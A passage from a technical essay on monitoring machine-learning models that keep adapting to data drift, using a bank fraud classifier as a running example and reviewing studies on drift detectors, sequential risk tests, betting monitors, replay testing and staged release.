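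Neither the world model nor the detectors adapted to the slower drift, although Hong describes it as absorbed. The world model had finished training before the test, and the detectors compared its errors with a fixed baseline from before the drift. The slower drift went undetected because, when the episode ended, it was still small compared with the normal errors. Atarmla analyses a different problem. A fixed monitor would probably detect a steadily growing distortion if it had more time, whereas a self-calibrating one can keep adapting to the distortion indefinitely.

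Hong also tested a distortion that swings up and down every 100 steps, and no detector found it on any robot. Hong argues that the upward and downward deviations cancel, and calls this failure a fundamental limit of monitoring by prediction error. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the detectors use squared errors, which are positive in both directions and can't cancel. The two distortions also differed in size. At a setting of 0.01, the steady distortion reached 7 by the end of an episode, while the swinging one never exceeded 0.01.

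The result for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is more worrying. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had signalled, because the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is fragile and fell in about half the episodes even with almost no drift, so the figures overstate the danger for sturdier machines. Still, they show that drift can cause harm before a monitor has collected enough data to detect it.

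### When a missed alarm matters

If a model has truly recovered from drift, an alarm won't improve its next prediction and may make things worse by triggering a reset. If the detector's only purpose is to start adaptation, a missed alarm doesn't matter when the model adapts without it.

However, the people responsible for the system lose the alarm that would have prompted them to look for the cause. Suppose thieves are copying cards at one chain of petrol stations, and the bank's classifier learns to flag the copied cards from reviewers' labels within a few hours. The error rate returns to 10% before any alarm goes off. The classifier works, but nobody at the bank warns the petrol stations or replaces the cards that the thieves have copied but not yet used. Tsung makes the same point about factories. If the controller compensates for a worn part and nobody finds the cause, the part keeps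 wearing until it fails.

The recovery may also be only apparent, because the bank measures errors against its own labels. If a software fault starts mislabelling 4% of payments in a consistent pattern, the classifier can learn that pattern. Its measured error rate then returns to 10% while its true error rate rises to as much as 14%.

An average can also hide a change. Suppose one payment in six is foreign, and an update lowers the bank's error rate on domestic payments from 8% to 7% but raises it on foreign payments from 20% to 25%. The overall error rate is still 10%, but customers who travel are worse off.

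Whether a system should absorb a change therefore depends on its cause, which the monitored data may not reveal. Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, faced this choice with 45 electric motors on 15 ships. Their monitor compares each motor's temperature with a prediction and signals if the motor runs too hot. On several ships, maintenance of the cooling system had permanently lowered the temperatures, in one case by about 7 degrees. The monitor should adjust to such a drop but not to overheating.

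Researchers added simulated overheating faults to real motor data and compared a monitor that didn't adapt with two that corrected for drift. They also reversed the real drifts to see what would have happened if the motors had become warmer.

| Baseline temperature | Monitor | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Higher | No adaptation | 189 | 58 |
| Higher | Adapts after detecting drift | 10 | 95 |
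| Higher | Adapts continuously | 4 | 95 |
| Unchanged | No adaptation | 13 | 66 |
| Unchanged | Adapts after detecting drift | 9 | 61 |
| Unchanged | Adapts continuously | 4 | 57 |
| Lower | No adaptation | 4 | 68 |
| Lower | Adapts after detecting drift | 9 | 30 |
| Lower | Adapts continuously | 4 | 30 |

After a rise in temperature, adaptation removed nearly all the false alarms but increased missed faults from 58 to 95. The monitor without adaptation treated every motor as too hot after the rise, so it signalled more readily whether or not there was a fault. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the adaptive monitors learned to accept 37 faults as normal. When the baseline stayed the same or fell, the adaptive monitors missed fewer faults.

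Tveten and Stakkeland consider masking a real fault the worst case for such a system, and they guard against it with a time lag. The correction ignores the most recent data, and the lag should be longer than any plausible fault, so that an overheating motor sets off the alarm before its temperatures can influence the baseline. This safeguard requires faults to develop clearly faster than drift. Overheating develops within hours, while Tveten and Stakkeland count a change as drift only if it lasts more than a day. A fault that developed over weeks would enter the baseline. The bank has no such clear difference in speed, because a fraud campaign and a seasonal change in shopping can both last for weeks.

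They also tested a simple alarm with a fixed limit of 130°C. It missed no faults and raised at most one false alarm in each scenario, but it typically gave only 15 minutes' warning before the motor would have failed, compared with 42 to 56 minutes for the adaptive monitors. Choosing a limit that low also required detailed records of how the motors normally run. They suggest using both, with the adaptive monitor giving early warnings and the fixed limit as a backup.

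## Designing a monitor for a model that keeps changing

The monitor for a self-adjusting model has to measure the model's current accuracy, changes in the world and changes in the model itself, and no single statistic can measure all three. The live model's error rate shows its current accuracy, but adaptation can hold that rate steady while fraud changes. The error rate of a frozen model on the same payments is a better sign of outside change. The share of payments on which the two models disagree shows how much the live model has changed.

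The table gives four invented cases for the bank, in percent.

| What happened | Live error | Frozen error | Disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Fraud changed and the live model adapted | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| An update damaged the live model | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Fraud changed and the live model did not adapt | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Live error alone isn't enough to tell the first case from the second, or an unsuccessful adaptation from a harmful one. Even all three numbers leave some doubt, because the last row would look the same if reviewers had started to mislabel payments. Someone would have to examine the payments to check.

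Measuring disagreement requires no labels, and it gives an upper bound on how much the updates can have raised the error rate. If two yes-or-no classifiers disagree on 1% of a set of payments, their error rates on that set can differ by at most 1 percentage point.

### Testing for a harmful rise in error

For present accuracy, the bank needs an alarm that ignores harmless drift and stays reliable when staff check it every day. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed such a test. It compares two hypotheses:

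$$H_0:\ \bar R_t\le R_0+\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } t,\qquad H_1:\ \bar R_t>R_0+\varepsilon\ \text{ for some } t.$$

Here $R_0$ is the model's expected error before launch, $\bar R_t$ is its average expected error over the first $t$ cases after launch, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase in error that the operator will tolerate. Nobody knows either error exactly, so the test computes an upper bound on $R_0$ from labelled data and a lower bound on $\bar R_t$ from the cases so far. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than $\varepsilon$.

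An ordinary 95% bound is reliable for a single check scheduled in advance. If the bank recomputes it daily, each check is another chance for a false alarm. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among all future checks, giving check number $i$ a share proportional to $1/i^2$. The first check then has a 3% chance of a false alarm, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. This keeps the overall chance within 5%, but makes the bounds looser than necessary because successive checks use nearly the same data.

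Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. Newer constructions account for the overlap between checks and give tighter bounds. If the rise in error stays within the tolerance, the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most $\delta$, whereas most of the detectors described earlier will eventually raise one.

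The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum, but it allows the distribution to keep changing. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently caused harm, although it looked the mildest to a person. An alarm for any change in the images would also have gone off for the harmless distortions.

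*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also uses a betting-based method to control false alarms during continuous monitoring. The software library MAPIE implements Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure in three steps: setting an acceptable error level on reference data, updating the error estimate as labels arrive, and signalling when the estimate's lower bound exceeds that level.

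### The delay from averaging since launch

The average $\bar R_t$ covers everything since launch, so a long record of good performance dilutes new errors. Suppose the bank sets its limit at 15%, and the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 10,000 payments. The average passes 15% only after another 10,000 payments, which takes just over three days at 3,000 payments a day. If the jump comes after a year, the average takes another year to pass the limit. If the error rate rises to only 16%, the average takes five times as long as the model had already been running.

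These figures leave out statistical uncertainty and late labels, both of which add to the delay. The test is working correctly, but its hypothesis is about the average since launch, while the bank wants to know the current accuracy.

One remedy is to start a new test every day and act on the first alarm from any of them. A test that began just before the jump has little old data to dilute the new errors. But with so many tests, the bank can no longer limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. It can only guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ periods. With $\delta=0.05$ and one new test a day, that is only 20 days. Guaranteeing an average of at least a year requires a $\delta$ of about 0.27% for each test, which makes the tests slower to detect real problems.

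Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, detect changes using confidence bounds computed backwards from the present. The larger the rise in error, the shorter the expected delay in detecting it. For a bank that plans to run its classifier for years, this kind of method is more suitable than a single average of the error since launch.

### Monitoring an adapting model without labels

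Test-time adaptation makes monitoring harder because the model changes with each batch and no labels arrive. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to this setting. The hypothesis compares the original model's error before launch with the average error of all the adapted models, each measured on the batch it had to predict.

In place of the unknown errors, they use the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives its preferred class. A prediction counts as suspect if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Every error is either suspect or not, so

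$$\text{error}=\text{suspect}-\text{suspect but right}+\text{wrong but not suspect}.$$

Without labels, the monitor can measure only the share of suspect predictions. Schirmer and colleagues therefore assume that the average share of "suspect but right" predictions is no larger than its value on the original labelled data plus the average share of "wrong but not suspect" ones. It follows that

$$\text{average error}\ \ge\ \text{average share suspect}-\text{original share suspect but right}.$$

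Suppose 12% of the bank's labelled calibration payments are suspect, with 8% of all the payments both suspect and wrong and 4% suspect but right. Another 2% are wrong but not suspect, so the total error is 10%. If 25% of payments later become suspect, the formula gives an error of at least 21%.

That conclusion fails if the model has only become more cautious. The model might be right on 15 points of the suspect 25% and wrong on the other 10, while another 2% of all payments are still wrong but not suspect. The true error would then be 12%, and the alarm would be false. The assumption rules out this case, but the bank can check the assumption only with new labels.

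The monitor can also miss a harmful change, even when the assumption holds, because the guarantee only limits false alarms. If thieves imitate ordinary customers, the model may let their payments through with full confidence. The suspect share then stays at 12% and the lower bound at 8%, while the true error rises to 20%.

Adaptation also changes what the uncertainty score means. Tent, for example, makes a model more confident whether or not it becomes more accurate. So after every update, Schirmer and colleagues run the new model on the same labelled calibration data and choose the value of $\lambda$ that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They used 1,000 labelled examples, but 100 worked almost as well, with a slight delay when the drift was gradual.

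They tested four adaptation methods, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and up to a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The image streams covered several kinds of change:

- On ordinary ImageNet photographs without drift, the monitor stayed silent.
- On photographs with severe artificial noise, it raised an alarm within 25 batches of 32 images for every method.
- On American school portraits, with training data from 1930 to 1969 and test data from 1970 to 2013, it detected the harmful rise in error.
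- On satellite images from 2015 to 2017, the error rose but stayed within the tolerance, and the monitor correctly stayed silent.

A monitor that simply averaged the uncertainty scores worked much worse. It missed the problem on the school portraits for every adaptation method and, for one method, raised a false alarm on the unchanged photographs.

Schirmer and colleagues also deliberately caused a collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images. The model soon gave every image the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. Recalibration is probably why a monitor based on uncertainty works here, even though a collapsed model can be fully confident. The collapsed model also gets nearly all the labelled calibration images wrong, so the best threshold marks almost every prediction as suspect.

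Recalibration can't do this for a new fraud tactic that is absent from the calibration data. Uncertainty also didn't work as a substitute for error with methods that adapt only a network's last layer. The uncertainty scores varied too little at first, and the monitor missed severe drift. The distance from each image's internal representation to the nearest class's typical representation worked better. An operator therefore has to choose a substitute for error that suits the adaptation method, and needs some labelled data containing drift to test that choice.

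### When one error stream drives both updates and alarms

When labels arrive, a system can use the live model's errors both to update the model and to decide when to raise an alarm. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested this design on time-series forecasts with three pretrained models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) and five public data streams: two from electrical transformers and one each for weather, electricity use and road traffic.

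The forecasting models stayed frozen. A small adapter corrected their forecasts using a learned slope and intercept for each of the next 96 time steps. After each outcome, the adapter and the monitor both received the size of the corrected forecast's error relative to the error the adapter had predicted.

Their monitor tracks the money of a bettor who starts with 1 unit and bets that the errors have become unusually large. For each new error score, it computes $p$, the share of earlier scores that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. It then multiplies the money by $a\,p^{a-1}$, where $a$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the style of betting. With $a=0.5$ and $p=0.01$, the money grows fivefold. With $a=0.5$ and $p=0.5$, it shrinks to about 71% of its previous value.

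The monitor raises an alarm at 20 units. If the scores are exchangeable, so that their order makes no difference, these bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The real monitor averages over 19 values of $a$.

Overlapping forecasts break the condition. With hourly data, a forecast made at noon covers the next 96 hours, and the one made at 1 p.m. covers 95 of the same hours. One unusual hour therefore enters 96 consecutive scores, and the monitor counts it as new evidence each time. With $a=0.5$, two consecutive scores with $p=0.01$ multiply the money by 25, enough for an alarm.

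Han and colleagues prove that such scores are not exchangeable, even if the forecasts are perfect apart from independent random noise. In an exchangeable sequence, every pair of scores must be related in the same way. Here, neighbouring scores share 95 of their 96 terms and are dependent, while scores 96 steps apart share none and are independent.

They then ran a simulation without drift and changed only the overlap between forecasts. Each setting had 60 runs of 20,000 steps, so the guarantee allows at most three false alarms on average. With a monitor that was given the true values, 2 or 3 runs raised an alarm when every forecast had fresh noise, depending on the random numbers used to break ties. When neighbouring forecasts shared outcomes, 58 or 59 runs did. With the adapter learning, the same change raised the number from 1 or 2 to 54 or 55.

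Using only every 96th score restores the guarantee for the monitor that has access to the truth. The proof doesn't cover a learning adapter, because its parameters still carry information from earlier outcomes, but false alarms also fell in the simulation.

### False alarms on real streams

On the real streams, the monitor raised at least one alarm in each of the 135 runs without artificial faults. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because real data can contain genuine changes, so the simulation is stronger evidence that overlap causes false alarms. A replay of the saved scores also supports this explanation. Consecutive scores led to an alarm in 63% of cases, while the same number of scores taken 96 steps apart led to one in 3%.

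Han and colleagues also ran the monitor on the errors of the frozen models, with no learning. It raised an alarm in all 45 runs when they judged the errors against a fixed scale, and in 39 of 45 when the scale followed the latest 250 outcomes. The adapter therefore wasn't the only problem, as the forecasts' errors were already strongly correlated over time. A frozen model is a useful comparison, but it doesn't make an invalid alarm valid.

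Adaptation can itself cause false alarms. In another simulation without drift, the adapter started with a poor estimate of the noise and gradually improved it. The monitor flagged this improvement as drift in all 60 runs. When Han and colleagues held the estimate fixed, the monitor raised an alarm in only 1 to 3 runs in each test. A longer warm-up also solved the problem. Holding the estimate fixed did not help on the real streams, where the monitor still raised an alarm in every run.

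The adapter itself usually made forecasts worse. Han and colleagues tested it with two kinds of feedback that a deployed system could receive. It either waited 96 steps for all the outcomes of a forecast or used each outcome as it arrived. The adapted forecasts were less accurate than the frozen ones in 29 of 30 comparisons, with a median error 60% higher when the adapter waited for all the outcomes and 34% higher when it used each one as it arrived.

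When the feedback revealed all 96 future outcomes at once, which is impossible in practice, the adapter won 12 of 15 comparisons. A test that releases labels too early can thus make a harmful adapter look useful. With realistic delays, ORCA, another method for correcting forecasts, beat the frozen models in all 12 comparisons outside the weather stream, so the loss doesn't extend to every adapter.

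### When the response does the damage

After an alarm, the system multiplied the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty by four, so that the next outcomes would move its parameters further. It also raised the rate of change that the adapter assumed and fixed the rate at which the adapter discounted old data. Han and colleagues call the first step a soft reset. Unlike the resets in image classification, it does not return the parameters to their original values.

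The table gives the mean squared error on the weather stream with feedback 96 steps late and no artificial faults. The adapter's figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Forecast | TiRex | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frozen model | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Adapter without a monitor | 0.29 | 5.75 | 0.52 |
| Adapter with the full response | 0.52 | 8.74 | 1.63 |
| Adapter with the response but no soft reset | 0.32 | 2.33 | 0.32 |

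The full response made the adapter worse with all three models, and removing the soft reset avoided most of that damage. When feedback was immediate, which is impossible in practice, errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs with the full response, compared with one run when Han and colleagues removed the soft reset and none when they used no monitor. Such failures were rare under every response when feedback was delayed, so the 60 failures cannot be used to predict how often a deployed system would fail.

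Han and colleagues also corrupted 5% of the labels that the adapter received. In some runs they added isolated extreme values, in others they shifted a block of labels by a constant amount, and in others they held a block at one value. The next table shows the change in error relative to the same system with clean labels, with realistic delays. Each range covers the four streams other than weather.

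| Response | Isolated extremes | Constant offset | Stuck value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | +47% to +480% | +73% to +594% | +11% to +103% |
| Monitor with full response | +18% to +318% | +82% to +584% | +55% to +397% |
| Fixed cutoff | −1% to +1% | +65% to +234% | +94% to +727% |

The fixed cutoff shrinks or skips any update with an extreme error. It almost eliminated the harm from isolated bad labels but greatly increased the harm from stuck ones, so a designer who tested it only on isolated ones would have thought it nearly perfect. It also treated about a third of clean updates as extreme, although its formula should have flagged only one in a thousand.

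### What the frozen errors revealed

In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues added a lasting shift to the streams and used a detector designed to find a change that starts at an unknown time. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the frozen models' errors, and in none of the 45 when it monitored the adapter's errors. In matching runs without the shift, it raised no alarms on the frozen models' errors.

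The adapter had adjusted to the change within 96 steps, while the frozen model's errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal size for at least 2,000. The detector still failed to detect 17 changes within the time limit, and its theoretical false-alarm rate did not apply because the errors were not independent. A live version that used only every 96th score eventually raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs with a shift, but also in 8 of 45 runs without one.

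Switching to the frozen model after every alarm can increase error, however. Although the adapter did harm in normal conditions, its error after a real shift was only 16% to 73% of the frozen model's on every stream except the weather stream, where it was 2 to 323 times as large.

After their first version failed, Han and colleagues had some success with a weighted mixture of the two forecasts, which gives more weight to whichever has had the smaller total error. With delayed feedback, the mixture kept nearly all of the adapter's advantage after the shift on streams other than weather. On the weather stream, it limited the extra error to between 2% and 18% of the frozen model's error. The weights depend on the labels, so corrupted labels can still skew them.

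### Why the two studies can both be right

Schirmer and colleagues report a monitor that works on adapting models, while Han and colleagues report one that raises alarms almost everywhere. The results are compatible because the studies differ in several ways that affect the guarantee.

Schirmer and colleagues assume that cases are independent, and they shuffled their test images. Each image has its own label, which their monitor never uses. Han and colleagues forecast 96 steps of a continuous process, so neighbouring cases share recent conditions and outcomes, and their alarm uses those outcomes directly.

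The alarms also test different claims. The monitor for images tests whether average error has risen by more than a tolerance, and it allows the distribution to change. The betting monitor tests for any departure from exchangeability, whether or not forecasts have become worse, so seasonal errors can set it off even when the average error stays the same.

The bank's payments fall between these two cases. Each payment has its own label, so the bank avoids the overlap found in the forecasts. But one stolen card can produce 20 related payments, which are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. A monitor without labels can also miss a change in $p(y|X)$, so its success on shuffled images gives the bank little reason to do without labels.

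### Separating changed inputs from changed answers

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two betting monitors to narrow down the cause of an alarm. One monitor receives only the inputs, while the other receives inputs and labels. The second can adjust to a mild change in the inputs by giving more weight to past examples that resemble the new ones.

They illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from a patient's age. If a hospital starts to receive more young adults, whom the training data cover well, the input monitor detects the change and the main monitor adjusts without raising an alarm. If it receives patients much older than any in the training data, both monitors raise an alarm, because no weighting can make up for the missing examples. If a new strain of an infection becomes especially severe in children while the mix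 of ages stays the same, only the main monitor raises an alarm, which points to a change in $p(y|X)$.

This would help the bank distinguish holiday travel from a new fraud tactic. The diagnosis is less clear when both kinds of change happen together, for example if thieves start using foreign shops that few customers visited before. The method also needs labels, and its guarantee depends on the weights correctly describing the change in the inputs. Prinster and colleagues later added an assumption missing from their original theory. They say the correction does not affect the practical or experimental claims.

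The weights adjust the monitor's baseline but do not account for updates to the classifier, so the bank would still need a frozen model to tell changes in fraud from changes in its own system.

### A monitoring procedure

The bank could combine these methods in five steps. All the costs below are illustrations unless they refer to a published experiment.

1. **Keep a frozen copy and run it on every payment.** This roughly doubles the computing cost of scoring, which is small for a simple classifier but may be large for a big neural network. The copy also ages. After a permanent change in fraud, its error stays high, so it is less useful for detecting the next change. The bank can add a newer frozen copy after people have reviewed it, but should keep the old one for a while. Otherwise, a slow change can disappear from the comparison with each replacement.

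2. **Label a random sample.** Investigators could check 100 payments a day, including blocked ones, by contacting the cardholders. At €10 each, this costs €1,000 a day. A week's sample of 700 measures a 10% error rate with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Both models should use the same sample, because payments on which they agree then cancel out of the comparison. If they disagree on 4% of payments, the difference between their error rates has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, compared with 1.6 if each model had its own sample of 700. The bank may be able to manage with fewer labels by using the method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, which combines a few true labels with predictions.

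3. **Use outcomes that don't overlap.** The windows in the alarm should share no payments, and each stolen card should count only once per window. The cost is less data and a slower alarm. In hourly forecasting with a 96-hour horizon, for example, the monitor gets one score every four days, or about 91 a year. Spacing removes shared outcomes but not every form of dependence. With every 96th score, the live monitor of Han and colleagues still raised an alarm in 10 or 11 of 45 runs without artificial faults, when a valid 5% guarantee would allow about two. The bank should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own past data before it relies on the formula.

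4. **Monitor update activity separately.** Each day, the bank can record how far the threshold has moved, how many updates it has made and how often the live and frozen models disagree. These figures cost almost nothing to collect and arrive before the labels do. The expense is in staff time, because every extra signal brings more false alarms, and a useful adaptation also produces a lot of activity. An unusual value should therefore lead to extra labels or an investigation, not an automatic reset.

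5. **Test the response together with the alarm.** The bank should replay past payments with realistic label delays, then add lasting shifts, isolated bad labels and long runs of bad labels. For each test, it should compare the chosen response with no response and with the frozen model, and include periods without faults to measure the cost of false alarms. Such testing takes a lot of computing. Han and colleagues ran 450 trials per variant for each main type of feedback, covering 15 pairs of model and stream, ten label conditions and three random seeds. The bank can reuse many of the recordings when it tests updates before release, but it has to repeat the trials whenever it changes the adapter, because a response that was safe for the old one may damage the new one.

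## Testing updates before release and recovering from bad ones

A retrained classifier can be more accurate than the old one and still make the system worse. Suppose a bank's new classifier makes fewer errors on last month's payments but flags 400 a day instead of 200. The bank's reviewers can check only 200 a day, so a backlog builds up and labels arrive later. Corrections that were safe with a short delay may then overshoot. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal this, so the bank has to test the detector, the update rule, the switching rule, the flow of labels and the monitor together.

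### Replaying past payments

In a replay, the whole system processes recorded payments in their original order, as if they were arriving now.

1. Release each label on the date it originally arrived. Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series*, apply the same restriction to a model that predicts the quality of sintered iron ore. If laboratory results take $\tau$ steps, an update at time $t$ can learn only from cases up to $t-\tau$.
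2. Make two copies of the stream. Leave one as it is and insert a known change into the other, for instance by relabelling a third of small midday supermarket payments as fraud from day 61 onwards.
3. Run three versions of the system on both copies: a frozen model, a passive version that updates every week and a version that updates when its detector signals. Start them all from the same parameters.
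4. Repeat the runs with noisier labels, with a change that takes three months to develop, and with one that disappears after three weeks and later returns.
5. Repeat everything from different starting dates, because a single run may go well by luck.

The frozen model shows how much harm the change does if the system doesn't respond, and the passive version shows whether the detector improves on regular updates. Label delays are easy to leave out, but they can reverse the result, as they did for the forecast adapter that Han and colleagues tested.

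Twenty runs without an unnecessary update give 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of such runs would contain one. The copy without the inserted change still contains any real drift from those months, so some updates on it may be justified. Shuffling the payments across dates removes that drift, but it also removes the seasonal patterns and clusters of related fraud that cause false alarms in practice, so the bank should test both the original and shuffled orders.

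*Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) summarises Shaker and Hüllermeier's framework, which uses three streams. One contains only the old pattern, one contains only the new pattern, and the third moves gradually from the old pattern to the new one. The stream with only the new pattern shows the performance the system should eventually reach.

Replay is least reliable where the new system would have made different decisions from the old one. Suppose that, out of 3,000 payments a day, the new system would let through 60 that the old system blocked. The bank has no labels for those payments, so the new system's error rate is uncertain by 2 percentage points, possibly more than the difference the test was meant to detect. The bank can narrow that range by letting through a random sample of the payments the old system would block, which gives it labels for them.

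Recorded payments also cannot show how thieves or reviewers would have reacted to the candidate. Developers of AI coding tools have the same problem. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 account of the coding model Composer, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who uses it.

### Measuring the whole loop

Average error over a replay hides most of what the bank needs to know. These measurements cover the rest.

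| Measurement | Definition for the bank |
|---|---|
| Error during drift | Extra errors between the change and recovery, compared with the same system on the stream without the change |
| Error after drift | Average error rate in the month after recovery |
| Recovery time | Days from the change until the error rate returns to within 1 point of its expected new level and stays there for a week |
| Switches | Changes of mode per 100 days |
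| Actions on unchanged data | Updates, resets and switches per 100 days on the stream without the inserted change |
| Largest departure | Highest share of reference payments on which the live and validated models disagree |
| Time until a person is told | Time from the change to the first alert that reaches staff |

The bank needs both the first and third measurements because a system that recovers faster can still do more harm. At 3,000 payments a day, a version with 6 percentage points of extra error for 20 days makes 3,600 extra errors, while one with 2 points for 40 days makes 2,400.

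Published recovery times are hard to compare because researchers measure them between different events. Suppose fraud changes on day 0, the bank's detector signals the change on day 33, and the error rate returns to normal on day 40, so customers are affected for 40 days. Zhao and colleagues count from detection until the error falls below a threshold, which gives seven days. Tahmasbi and colleagues count from the drift until the model has learned only from data that follow the new pattern. This gives 33 days if the bank switches to such a model on day 33, even if the model is still inaccurate.

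Shaker and Hüllermeier measure recovery time from when performance falls below 95% of its level on the old pattern until it exceeds 95% of the level on the new pattern. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, measurement starts only when accuracy drops below 85.5%, so a rise in the error rate from 10% to 14% would not count.

Detection and recovery are clearer when reported separately, as in *NOMAD* (2025), which describes a system that chooses which of several models to run on each event in a data stream. When the system started with wrong assumptions about how common each class was, its detector took 150 to 250 events to signal a problem, and performance took another 200 to 500 events to recover.

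Recovery time also limits how often the data can change before the model is always recovering. A proof in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the fact that, with $K$ changes and a recovery time of at most $\tau$, a model spends at most $(K+1)\tau$ steps recovering. The extra $\tau$ covers the initial period, when the model starts running on live data. With three changes a year and a recovery time of 40 days, the bank's model could spend up to 160 days of its first year recovering.

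If accuracy stays low, the task itself may have become harder. To separate this from slow adaptation, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, divide a model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the period in question:

$$g(t,\tau)=\frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}.$$

Here $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy at time $\tau$ of a model trained at time $t$. Their Temporal Adaptation Score makes the same comparison using averages over several later periods. The Stability Horizon is the longest time after training at which the ratio is still at or above a chosen level.

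In a test of the score on American school portraits, one model around 1970 was 99% accurate on portraits from its training period and 77% accurate on later ones. Its score, the ratio of its accuracy on the later portraits to the retrained models' average, was still about 90%. The retrained models therefore averaged only about 86%, so harder pictures accounted for roughly 13 of the 22 lost points. In a replay, the bank could use the same ratio to avoid blaming its update rule for fraud that no model could have caught.

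The calculation needs labels for the whole period and a retrained model for every step, so it suits replays better than live monitoring. A third measure, the Drift Horizon, is less useful. It adds up changes in raw accuracy without the division, so harder data count as drift. On satellite images it averaged about six years for most models. Iovine and colleagues interpret this as a common limit on adaptation, but the data covered at most six later years. For the one model whose yearly values they list, eight of the ten are a placeholder value used when the total never crossed the threshold.

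Before the test, the bank should set a limit on how long it can take to alert a person. arc42, a project that publishes templates for software documentation, gives a sample requirement for a fraud model: if the score distribution differs too much from the approved baseline in two consecutive 15-minute windows, staff must receive an alert within an hour of the first window. If the system adapts before any alert is sent, the bank should record in the replay results that nobody was told.

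### Shadow running and limited release

In shadow running, a candidate scores live payments while the current system makes every decision. The delivery company DoorDash calls this "dark shipping" and uses it to release fraud models quickly without giving up reliability. Shadow running can reveal technical faults that a replay misses, such as an input that the live system calculates differently. However, a self-adjusting candidate in shadow learns from labels that the current system's decisions produced, so it may update differently once it makes the decisions itself.

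A limited release gives the candidate control over a random share of cases. The bank should assign cards rather than single payments, so that each customer deals with one version. It can then compare error rates between the groups, but small differences take a lot of data to detect. If the error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of labelled cases needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

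The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits how often two equally good versions appear to differ. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a rise from 10% to 11%, the bank needs about 14,700 labelled payments per group. Collecting them takes over seven days if each group supplies 2,000 a day, and nearly ten if the bank splits its own 3,000 payments a day evenly. Payments on the same card tend to resemble each other, so the bank needs more payments than this.

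An even split exposes half the customers to an unproven model. If only 5% of cards get the new model, the large comparison group reduces the number of payments needed from the small group to about 8,000. At 150 payments a day, collecting them takes 54 days, and the labels then take another month to arrive.

*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* tries to avoid that wait by using a second model to predict when the fraud model will be wrong. On two datasets from a payment network, it detected worsening performance better than statistical tests and recent drift detectors. But the second model also learned from past cases, so it may miss a new fraud tactic. The bank could stop a release early based on the second model's warnings, but should still wait for labels before completing one.

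Shadow running needs fewer labels than a limited release because both models score the same payments. If they disagree on 2% of payments, about 1,560 labelled payments are enough to detect a 1-point difference in accuracy. Investigators who check a random 100 a day would need 16 days. Shadow running is therefore the better test of accuracy, but a limited release is still necessary to find out how customers, reviewers and thieves respond.

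### When updates arrive faster than test results

A bank that updates its model every hour cannot usefully test each update separately. At 2,000 labelled payments a day, each group gets about 83 an hour, enough to detect only a rise from 10% to about 26%. The labels also arrive a month later, after the bank has made about 720 more updates. Testing every update at the 5% level would also give about one false result a day.

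The bank can instead test the update rule. For three months, it could assign half its cards to the self-adjusting system, with hourly updates running, and half to a frozen model. With 135,000 payments in each group, it could detect a difference of about a third of a point. The result would apply to the rule under the conditions of those months. If fraud stayed stable during the test, the bank would still need replays to judge how the rule responds to drift.

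Approving a rule is safer if the bank also limits how far the rule may move the model from the validated version. Updates within that limit could go out automatically, and any larger change would need its own test. The bank must compare each update with the validated model rather than with its predecessor, because many small losses can add up. If it accepts any update that is at most half a percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates can raise the error rate from 10% to 15% even though each passes the check.

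Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated it for medical software that developers modify repeatedly. Accuracy regularly declined under approval policies without error guarantees. Two policies that controlled the error rate across the whole series of modifications limited the decline and still approved most useful changes. After real drift, the original model is easy to beat, so the bank should also compare each candidate with the best recently checked version.

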